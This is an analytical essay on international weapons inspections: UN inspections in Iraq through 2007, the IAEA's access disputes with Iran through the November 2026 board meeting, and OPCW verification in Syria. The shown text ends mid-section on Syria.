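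The agreement averted an attack and opened places that Iraq had said inspectors would never see. But Iraq had weeks to prepare, so the tours revealed little about what the compounds had held the previous autumn. The agreement also gave eight sites a privileged status that no earlier resolution had given them. Kelley concludes more broadly from Iraq that inspectors struggle to recover rights once they have given them away. The Council needed more than four years and the threat of an invasion to recover the rights given up in this agreement.

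### Withdrawal in 1998, return in 2002

In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with searches for banned weapons, and at the end of October it halted monitoring too. It let inspectors resume work in November, when American air strikes were about to begin. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain started four days of bombing. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back, which is often wrongly described as expelling them.

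The Council then asked a panel led by Celso Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat, to suggest what to do next. The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, and recommended dealing with the remaining questions as part of a stronger monitoring system.

The Council took up this idea in Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council offered to suspend sanctions for renewable 120-day periods if Iraq cooperated. Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq* (1999) lists 11 votes in favour, none against and four abstentions, by China, France, Malaysia and Russia. Because three of the five permanent members had abstained, Iraq could reasonably hope that sanctions would weaken if it waited. It kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years.

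In September 2002, after the United States had begun preparing to invade, Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, finding Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offering it a final opportunity to comply and warning of "serious consequences" if it didn't.

Inspectors gained several new powers that addressed obstruction they had met in the 1990s. They could now freeze ground and air traffic around a site, which would have helped in 1991, when lorries carried enrichment equipment out of a back exit. UNMOVIC and the IAEA, not Iraq, would decide how many inspectors a site required. Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* notes that the new resolution also overrode the 1998 memorandum on presidential sites. When reporters asked Hans Blix, then head of UNMOVIC, about unannounced visits to these sites, he replied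 that Iraq had not even raised the issue (Fox News, *Iraq OKs Searches of 'Special' Sites*).

Inspections restarted on 27 November 2002 and ended when the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, just before the invasion. In that time UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which were new to inspectors. The IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, including 27 new ones. Together they averaged nearly nine inspections a day.

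Iraq almost always gave inspectors prompt access to sites. In a report from early 2003, the Sanctions and Security project quotes the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, as saying that Iraq had consistently provided access "without conditions and without delay". The inspectors' other powers worked less well. Iraq held up flights by an American U-2 surveillance plane, on loan to UNMOVIC, until February. Many scientists refused to talk in private or insisted on recording the conversation, and no interviews took place abroad. A Council order requiring Iraq to allow private interviews could not remove a scientist's fear of what might happen to his family afterwards.

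### What did surprise visits find?

Surprise visits produced some of the best-known discoveries in Iraq, including the lorries carrying enrichment equipment and the nuclear papers found in September 1991. But inspectors rarely arrived at an important site by chance. Before the early visits, the United States and its allies briefed some inspectors in detail on where to go and what to look for. Inspectors hunting for centrifuge equipment carried the serial numbers of machines that European firms had sold to Iraq.

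Kelley also doubts that total surprise was often necessary. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they usually found it practical to agree times and places with their hosts. He makes an exception for seizing documents and raiding the trading companies that bought equipment for the programmes, because staff can destroy a file in minutes, while a uranium plant takes much longer to hide.

Import records did more than surprise visits to expose the biological weapons programme. Inspectors had been visiting its main factory, Al Hakam, for years, and Iraq told them the factory made animal feed. UNSCOM then learned from suppliers that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not explain the difference, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents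 for weapons but still denied putting them into bombs or missiles.

Iraq abandoned that denial in August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. It also disclosed its crash programme to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel, and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm, where it claimed Kamel had hidden them. Iraq released this information because it feared Kamel would tell the UN, and its disclosures mattered more than what he told the UN himself.

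Inspectors made few major discoveries in 2002–03. On an unannounced visit to an ammunition depot in January, they found about a dozen empty chemical warheads. In a scientist's home they found some 3,000 pages of documents, mostly on enriching uranium with lasers, but these added little to what the IAEA already knew. The most significant violation was revealed by Iraq's own declaration, which included test data showing that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, had flown 183 kilometres, well over the limit. UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles.

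Analysis could also clear Iraq of a charge. In March 2003, ElBaradei told the Council that letters describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. His staff had established this by comparing them with genuine documents. When rumours in the 1990s suggested that the huge Badush Dam near Mosul was cover for a nuclear project, a dam engineer from the US government joined an inspection and found nothing suspicious.

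Inspectors needed access to sites to use this information. A supplier's invoice can prove that a machine reached Iraq, but someone still has to go and find it. Access was much less productive when inspectors had no good lead, or when they could see a factory but could not prove what it was for.

### Did inspectors spy for the United States?

Foreign intelligence helped inspectors choose sites, but relying on it also exposed them to the accusation of spying that Iraq had made for years. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Further reports in March described American eavesdropping equipment that operated under cover of the inspections without UNSCOM's knowledge.

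Kelley's account shows that inspectors worked closely with Western intelligence from the start. Nearly all the Americans on the early nuclear teams came from intelligence units in the US Energy Department. Inspectors received briefings at the Gateway, a Western intelligence centre in Bahrain, before entering Iraq, and reported back there when they left. Kelley himself came from one of the department's weapons laboratories, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate these ties.

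Part of the defence was that the IAEA had no centrifuge experts of its own, and that people who know how to build a nuclear bomb tend to work for governments that have nuclear weapons. The United States had also offered to send its nuclear emergency team, with several hundred people on call, but the team did not go, partly because an all-American operation would not have been credible. Butler maintained that UNSCOM accepted outside help only to disarm Iraq.

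Even with good intentions, UNSCOM could not fully separate disarmament from spying. It had itself intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how officials hid weapons files when inspectors approached. The security services that organised the hiding also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors find files could also help the United States locate him. The December 1998 bombing hit some of those services, which made the accusation of spying easier to believe.

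The evidence supports the charge that the United States exploited the inspections for its own purposes, but not the broader claim that they were merely a cover for spying, because inspectors uncovered and destroyed weapons programmes. The affair led several Council members to lose confidence in UNSCOM and helped bring about its end.

To prevent a repeat, Blix promised that intelligence would flow "one way only", from governments to inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New U.N. Agency Plans Surprise Inspections in Iraq* (2000). UNMOVIC was also closer to the UN system than UNSCOM, which had drawn much of its money and staff from major Western countries, according to the Washington Institute. These changes made deliberate leaks less likely. But UNMOVIC still needed tips from governments, and Resolution 1441 encouraged them to suggest sites to search and people to interview.

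### Did the goal keep moving?

Iraq also complained that nothing it did would be enough. The wording of Resolution 687 partly supports this complaint, because it set different tests for different sanctions. The ban on Iraqi exports would end when the Council agreed that disarmament was complete. The Council would review the ban on most sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of the government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could cover almost anything.

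In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that disarmament alone would entitle Iraq to relief from sanctions. In 1998 Congress made it US policy to support removing Saddam Hussein from power. The United States could veto any decision that Iraq had met the test for exports, so Iraq had grounds to doubt that full compliance would bring the promised reward.

The usual reply is that Iraq itself kept changing what inspectors had to verify, by submitting one supposedly complete declaration after another and revising them when inspectors or defectors exposed omissions. After the revelations of 1995, UNSCOM would have been negligent to accept Iraq's next account without checking it.

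Each explanation fits different years. Iraq's lies are enough to explain why inspections continued until 1995. But by 1998, the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb. Russia wanted the Council to declare the nuclear investigation finished, but the United States refused. Some questions remained, and the IAEA intended to keep monitoring even if the investigation closed. Still, formally closing it would have shown Iraq that it could gain something by cooperating.

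### No active programme after 2003

After the invasion, the United States and its allies could search Iraq without permission from its government. They set up the Iraq Survey Group, and its weapons search was first led by David Kay, who had led the team trapped in the car park in 1991. In 2004 the group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of most of Iraq's chemical weapons in the early 1990s, and the group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, although searchers found some old chemical shells. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

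Before the war, in March 2003, the IAEA's ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and Kelley writes that they documented its absence thoroughly. UNMOVIC was less certain because Iraq had destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without keeping full records. Iraq later said that the missing weapons no longer existed, as Kamel had told UN interviewers in 1995. This was largely true, but Iraq couldn't prove it.

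This makes it hard to judge the Iraq inspections by what they found. In early 2003, the likelier explanation for the lack of discoveries was already that little was left to find, since inspectors had followed up foreign intelligence at many sites without success. American and British officials instead treated it as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. More months of inspections would have strengthened the case that little was left, although they could not have accounted for every missing shell.

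Finding nothing in 2003 doesn't prove that inspections alone had disarmed Iraq. Bombing destroyed some facilities, Iraq got rid of many weapons itself, and sanctions made it hard to buy replacements. Iraq also did not rebuild its nuclear programme between December 1998 and November 2002, when UN weapons inspectors were absent. Sanctions and fear of attack are probably much of the reason. But inspectors had removed or destroyed so much by 1998 that Iraq would have had to start again almost from nothing.

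### How the mandate ended

Inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, but their mandate lasted another four years. The occupying powers did not invite UNMOVIC back. Its remaining staff worked mostly from New York, where they studied satellite images and tried to trace equipment that had disappeared from monitored sites, including some missile engines that turned up in a scrapyard in Rotterdam.

In May 2003 the Council lifted most trade sanctions without the finding on disarmament that Resolution 687 had required. On 29 June 2007 it ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq team by 14 votes to none. Russia abstained, objecting that the Council still had no definitive UN account of what had happened to Iraq's weapons. The monitoring plan had never included a rule for when it should end, and it ended because the government it was meant to monitor no longer existed.

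## What happens when access depends on the suspected state's consent?

Iraq accepted inspection as a condition of a ceasefire. Iran has never faced such a condition, so the IAEA has worked there with the rights in Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, plus whatever further access the government agreed to. Since 2002 Iran has widened and withdrawn this access several times, usually as its relations with the United States and Europe improved or worsened.

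### Delays at four sites, 2002–05

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building a large nuclear plant near Natanz. The IAEA's ElBaradei asked about it the next month. He expected to visit in October but did not get there until February 2003, when he found a pilot plant with more than 100 centrifuges already in place. The underground halls beside it were meant for about 50,000 more.

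Inspectors met similar delays at three other places. Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Lashkar Ab'ad, west of the capital, had a laser laboratory. At Parchin, a military complex to the south-east, the agency suspected Iran had run explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons.

| Site | When inspectors asked | When they got in | What happened meanwhile |
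|---|---|---|---|
| **Natanz** | September 2002 | February 2003, after five months | Iran kept building |
| **Kalaye Electric** | February 2003 | Part of the site in March, all of it in May; samples in August, after six months | Iran renovated the premises |
| **Lashkar Ab'ad** | Summer 2003 | August 2003 | Iran had already dismantled the laser equipment in May; inspectors saw it in storage elsewhere in October |
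| **Parchin** | Autumn 2004 | One area in January 2005; a second in November 2005 | Nothing that inspectors could detect |

The delay at Natanz did little damage, because nobody could hide a plant of that size. Under the rule that applied then, Iran had to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one.

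The IAEA warned that the renovation at Kalaye Electric might spoil its samples, but they still contained enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's account. In October 2003, days before a deadline set by the agency's board, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The samples exposed a false statement by Iran. They also supported its claim to have bought second-hand parts abroad, which were probably the source of some of the particles.

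At Parchin, Iran let the inspectors choose one of four areas to visit. They found nothing suspicious there, and in February 2005 Iran told them a further visit was unjustified. It agreed to one eight months later. The agency later learned of a different building at Parchin that might have held a chamber for explosives tests. It asked to see the building in early 2012 but did not get in until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, scraping away soil and laying asphalt. Samples from the building contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion.

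Six months of building work did not remove all the traces at Kalaye Electric, but after three and a half years at Parchin, inspectors found almost nothing. Time was not the only difference between the sites, because centrifuge tests use uranium gas, which spreads widely, while some explosives tests use no uranium.

### The Additional Protocol without ratification

Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, after talks with Britain, France and Germany, but has never ratified it. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran still applied the protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 and from 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021. Those two periods cover a little over seven of the nearly 23 years since it signed.

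The first period ended when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran had applied the protocol voluntarily, so it could stop by sending a letter. Inspectors lost complementary access just when the board had decided that Iran's record required more scrutiny. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA inspections, later proposed a temporary protocol to prevent such a loss of access.

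Over the next few years Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the agency about the plant in September 2009, just before the United States, Britain and France revealed it, and let inspectors in five weeks later. Iran had gone back to the 180-day rule by then, although the agency maintained that it could not do so on its own. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could have asked to take samples at Fordow. Without it, they had no practical way to follow up a tip. The protocol still might not have exposed the plant sooner, because inspectors would have needed a reason to look there.

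The second period ended after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran received sanctions relief. The inspectors had no part in the dispute, but their access was one of the few things Iran could withdraw in response.

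### The 2015 deal's procedure, day by day

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 deal's formal name, bound Iran, the European Union and six powers: Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and the deal added a deadline for disputes over undeclared places:

- **Before the clock starts**, the IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation. This stage has no time limit.
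- **Day 0:** If the explanation is not good enough, the agency requests access and gives its reasons in writing.
- **Days 1 to 14:** The two sides negotiate. Iran can offer another way to settle the concern.
- **Days 15 to 21:** If they still disagree, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants advises what Iran should do. It decides by consensus or with five votes.
- **Days 22 to 24:** Iran carries out the decision.

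Each participant, including Iran, had one vote. The United States, the three European governments and the European Union had exactly the five votes needed to overrule Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left in May 2018, the Europeans had only four votes and could no longer win without Russia or China.

If Iran still refused on day 24, any participant could start a dispute process of up to 35 days and then notify the Security Council. Earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Permanent members can normally use the veto to protect an ally from sanctions, but here a veto would bring the sanctions back. A refusal could lead to sanctions about 89 days after the original request.

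Critics of the deal argued in 2015 that 24 days would let Iran clean up a suspected site. The experience at Kalaye Electric suggests that this is too short to remove every trace of work with uranium, but it is long enough to move computers, documents or a small rig for testing explosives. The lack of a time limit before the 24 days begin is a bigger weakness, because Iran would know which site was under suspicion well before then.

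### Monitoring terms and their planned end dates

The drafters gave the deal's monitoring measures different lifetimes, counted here from its implementation in January 2016.

| Measure | Length in the text | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| **The 24-day access procedure** | 15 years | 2031 |
| **Daily access to Natanz on request** | 15 years | 2031 |
| **Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows** | 20 years | 2036 |
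| **Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate** | 25 years | 2041 |
| **Additional Protocol** | No end date; Iran to seek ratification by October 2023 | None |

Much of the argument in 2015 was about what would happen when these terms expired, but Iran was unwilling to keep applying any of them that long. It stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal on 23 February 2021, after just over five years. By then the measure with the longest term, on uranium ore, had lasted about a fifth of its 25 years. Iran left some cameras running under a temporary arrangement, then removed 27 of them in June 2022 after the IAEA's board criticised it.

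### Two sites in 2020

In January 2020 the agency used the Additional Protocol to request access to two undeclared places where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused, saying the questions came from fabricated intelligence, a reference to documents that Israeli agents had stolen from a Tehran warehouse two years earlier. In June the board called on Iran to cooperate, and on 26 August the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached an agreement in Tehran. Crisis Group reports that inspectors had visited one site by the time Grossi briefed the board in September and were due to visit the second later that month.

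It took the agency more than seven months to use a right of access that requires 24 hours' notice. Satellite images of one site showed what looked like a clean-up from July 2019 onwards. In return for access, Iran received a joint statement that the agency had no further requests at that time to enter undeclared places. Even so, the samples contained uranium particles, and the agency's attempts to get an explanation for them led to the formal finding of a breach five years later.

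### When did the board find Iran in non-compliance?

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. DW gives the vote as 19 to three, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. The third paragraph of the resolution adopted that day, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), states that the board "finds" Iran's failures to be non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open bombed sites. But in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board only "recalls" its decision from a year earlier.

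Israel's bombing began the next day, so it cannot explain the failures that the board listed, which went back to 2019. They concerned three undeclared places: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin (one of the two sites in the 2020 dispute) and Turquzabad. According to the IAEA, Iran had kept nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it somewhere unknown. The board also said that Iran had sanitised locations and given explanations that were not technically credible.

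Iran answered the resolution by announcing a new enrichment site.

### What the strikes of June 2025 did to inspection

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the agency on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel attacked that day, and the agency cancelled the visit. The agency has not seen the plant since and does not know exactly where it is. Diplomats believe it lies in a tunnel complex that was among the targets. Under modified Code 3.1, which Iran had stopped applying in 2021, the agency would have received the design when Iran decided to build.

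The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks continued until 24 June. The agency stopped all inspections when Israel's attacks began and had withdrawn its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) counts seven bombed facilities in Iran that had held nuclear material, plus an unfinished reactor. Thirteen other declared facilities were not damaged in June 2025. The report puts Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium on the eve of the attacks at 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent usual for weapons. Inspectors had directly verified all but eight kilograms of the 60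 per cent material.

That 440.9 kilograms contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could be enough for one bomb. After further enrichment, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs, which matches the figure Grossi gave in an interview reported in The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

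Inspectors keep track of such material through an unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. As standard practice, it checks highly enriched uranium every month. After the strikes, the agency could not say how much uranium Iran had, in what form, or where. On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to report any move, but Iran has not since reported to the agency what happened to the stockpile.

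Satellite pictures have filled little of this gap. Early in 2026 the agency noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It could not tell what the vehicles were doing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, identified a surge in construction in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but said that its images could neither confirm nor disprove an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside.

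The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which inspection alone could not have done. It also ended the monthly account of the 60 per cent uranium, the agency's best-documented knowledge of the programme. Inspectors already had no reliable count of the centrifuges that Iran could install elsewhere, because they had been unable to enter its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

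### The Cairo understanding and the return of UN resolutions

In August 2025 Iran proposed a new arrangement. The agency would request visits to undamaged sites case by case. For bombed sites, Iran would send a report within a month of the arrangement's completion, and the two sides would then negotiate access. Grossi insisted that the existing safeguards agreement still applied.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. It restated the inspection procedures for all declared facilities and committed Iran to report on the bombed ones. In World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi said Iran would follow its new internal procedures, which would "open the way" to inspections. Iran, the suspected state, therefore still controlled when inspectors could enter the bombed sites.

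By then Britain, France and Germany had started the 2015 deal's process for restoring sanctions. The IAEA's board and Western governments hold that six earlier Security Council resolutions came back into effect on 28 September 2025, but Russia and China treat those resolutions as no longer in force.

On paper, the restored resolutions demand much of Iran. Resolution 1737 of 2006 orders it to suspend enrichment and give the IAEA whatever access it requests to verify the suspension. Resolution 1929 of 2010 requires Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement and modified Code 3.1, and to provide "access without delay to all sites, equipment, persons and documents" that the IAEA requests to settle its outstanding questions. The resolutions also call on Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol.

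That wording describes nearly the same access that Iraq had to grant after its defeat. The permanent members at first agreed about inspecting Iraq, but two of them now deny that the resolutions on Iran exist. No inspector has entered a bombed site as a result of those resolutions.

On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions. Iran cancelled the Cairo understanding the same day. Inspectors had not visited any bombed site in the ten weeks the understanding lasted. But by February 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the strikes, except a power plant still under construction.

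### A second war and a short-lived memorandum

The agency wrote to Iran in January 2026 that it could not rule out diversion, meaning the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use, unless Iran provided reports and access. Iran replied on 2 February that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency then reduced its request, offering to examine the plans of the Isfahan enrichment plant at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation so that no inspector would have to enter the tunnels. Grossi also advised on verification at indirect US-Iran talks in Geneva.

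On 28 February, two days after the second round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency again stopped its inspections. Satellite images showed damage to the entrances at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power plant. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June, with Iran's cooperation, but not to any other facility. The board adopted its resolution of 10 June by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions.

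A week later, on 17 June, Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, agreed on a memorandum, according to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian text of the IAEA's November report. Under it, a final deal would settle what should happen to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision, which would have required inspectors to find and measure the missing stock.

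Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Eleven days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the United States had stopped meeting all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. During this period the agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at the Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory, but Iran did not let inspectors in. Neither site had been damaged in June 2025.

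### The referral of 9 September 2026

The board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Twenty-three members voted in favour, China, Niger and Russia voted against, and eight members abstained. One member could not vote because it owed the agency money. The referral came 454 days after the non-compliance finding. In North Korea's case, only 51 days passed between a request for access and a finding.

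In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) explained the delay. They argued that the agency's statute obliges the board to report any finding of non-compliance, but that the board had held back in June, September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026, to give Iran time to change course. They said Iran had instead reduced its cooperation until inspectors had no access to any nuclear facility in the months before the September meeting. The sponsors called the resolution narrow and said it left room for a diplomatic settlement.

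The sponsors' legal point is sound, since the statute says the board "shall" report non-compliance. But they had treated this duty as optional for 15 months, which makes it harder to present the referral as purely technical. One of them was also bombing the country it accused of keeping inspectors out.

Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, centred his reply on that contradiction. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) said that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible" and that the board was blaming Iran for damage its attackers had caused. He said the agency had stopped inspections first, when it withdrew its staff for safety reasons. He cited two rules of treaty law that can excuse a state from its obligations when they become impossible to perform or when circumstances change fundamentally. He added that the agency had never reported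 the diversion of "one gram" of material, and that in 2015 the board had closed its file on Iran's past work.

Safety is a strong argument for keeping inspectors out during the weeks of heavy bombing and out of tunnels that may have collapsed. It is much weaker for the eight months between the two wars, when inspectors visited undamaged sites without incident. Iran also did not need to take anyone into a damaged building to send the agency an inventory or the plans of the Isfahan plant. The rule on impossibility applies when something indispensable to a treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, so it is hard to apply to this paperwork.

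Iran has a better reason for withholding the paperwork, though Najafi did not spell it out. The United States and Israel could learn where to strike from an accurate account of where the 60 per cent uranium is. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the openly pro-government Iranian agency ABNA24, reports that officials in Tehran fear inspectors' information will be used this way. It offers no evidence that the IAEA has passed on targets. But the United States used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq, which makes the fear reasonable, and Trump has repeatedly threatened further attacks.

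Najafi is wrong that non-compliance requires proof of diversion. The board found that Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared material, which is itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. In October Grossi answered the point about 2015, writing that the recent resolutions dealt with possible undeclared material the agency had identified later, not with the issues in the old file.

On the day of the vote, Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia and China can each veto any new measure in the Security Council, so new sanctions are unlikely. Two weeks after the vote, Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

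There is some evidence for the Russian and Chinese view that pressure backfires. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the board reported it to the Security Council in 2006, removed cameras after the 2022 resolution and cancelled the Cairo understanding after the November 2025 resolution. But it also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites throughout 15 months in which the board postponed its referral, so holding off did not restore access either.

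### The board meeting of November 2026

The IAEA reported on 13 November that its position was largely unchanged. Inspectors had carried out their usual work at Bushehr in September and October and entered no other facility. The agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran had written on 3 November that American threats had removed the conditions for normal inspection.

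Grossi sought a compromise between these positions. In the report, which Arab News quotes, he acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and asked Iran to consider gradual, technical steps towards the inspectors' return. He had already suggested to the Security Council on 27 October that revisiting the Cairo understanding could help. He repeated the call for gradual steps at the board's 18 November meeting, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

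The meeting produced rival statements, and published accounts mention no new resolution. The four Western governments said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the damaged sites, and that Iran should seize the opportunity. Iran, China and Russia made verification conditional on an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and "credible assurances" that neither would recur, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* by Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster owned by Iran's ally Hezbollah. The IAEA cannot give such assurances, because only the United States and Israel can decide whether to attack again.

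## Can full access find everything that was hidden?

In Iran, inspectors know most of the places they want to see but can't get in. In Syria, the government has let them in since December 2024, but nobody has a complete list of places to look.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, have had the legal right to enter any site in Syria since 2013. Yet they found a hidden stock of bombs and rockets only in May 2026, well after rebels had overthrown the government that hid it. Because the government changed while the legal rules stayed the same, Syria is a good test of the common claim that cooperation matters more to inspections than legal power.

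### What Syria accepted in 2013

In August 2013 a nerve agent attack hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. US intelligence put the dead at more than 1,000, according to *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, an AFP report in the Hindustan Times. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied involvement, but under Russian and American pressure it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September to avoid air strikes.

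On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a special decision on Syria, and the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2118. Syria had to give inspectors immediate access to any site, declared or not, and to anyone the OPCW thought important to its work. The OPCW would also inspect sites that other members of the convention named as suspect, unless its director-general considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. These rights went further than a challenge inspection, which can leave a state several days to prepare.

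Enforcement was weaker. Resolution 2118 was binding, but any penalty for breaking it would have needed another Security Council vote, which Syria's ally Russia could veto.

Syria declared 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. A joint OPCW and UN mission worked in the country from October 2013 to September 2014 (Trapp, 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*). The declared chemicals left Syria in 2014, and other states hosted their destruction. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list (OPCW, 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*). This was a considerable achievement during a civil war, but it covered only what Syria had chosen to declare.

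### Questions about the declaration

In 2014, OPCW staff began checking Syria's declaration for gaps. They have since raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, or whose fate inspectors could not verify.

The process was slow, even for arms control. By November 2020 there had been 86 monthly OPCW reports and more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). That July, the Executive Council had given Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare every chemical weapon it still had, and resolve all the open issues. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote.

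Russia blames the OPCW for the delay. In September 2026 its representative told the Security Council that the OPCW had politicised the file for more than ten years and dragged it out to put pressure on Syria. This is hard to accept, because the weapons found that May show that the inspectors had good reason to doubt the declaration.

The right to enter any site did not help inspectors much during these years. They needed to know which sites to choose, and the government that had hidden the weapons controlled the officials and papers with that information. The Security Council could order Syria to open a building, but this was little use if officials denied that a file or warehouse existed.

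### New authorities, same rules

The OPCW holds that a change of government does not affect a state's duties under the convention. After Assad fell, the 2013 decision and Resolution 2118 remained the legal basis for inspections.

OPCW teams resumed work in Syria in March 2025. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that on the first two deployments the authorities gave them visas, security escorts and full access to sites and personnel (Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025)). The OPCW had information suggesting that over 100 locations beyond the 26 declared might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with people who had worked on the programme. They judged that Syria might have to declare at least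 four of these locations.

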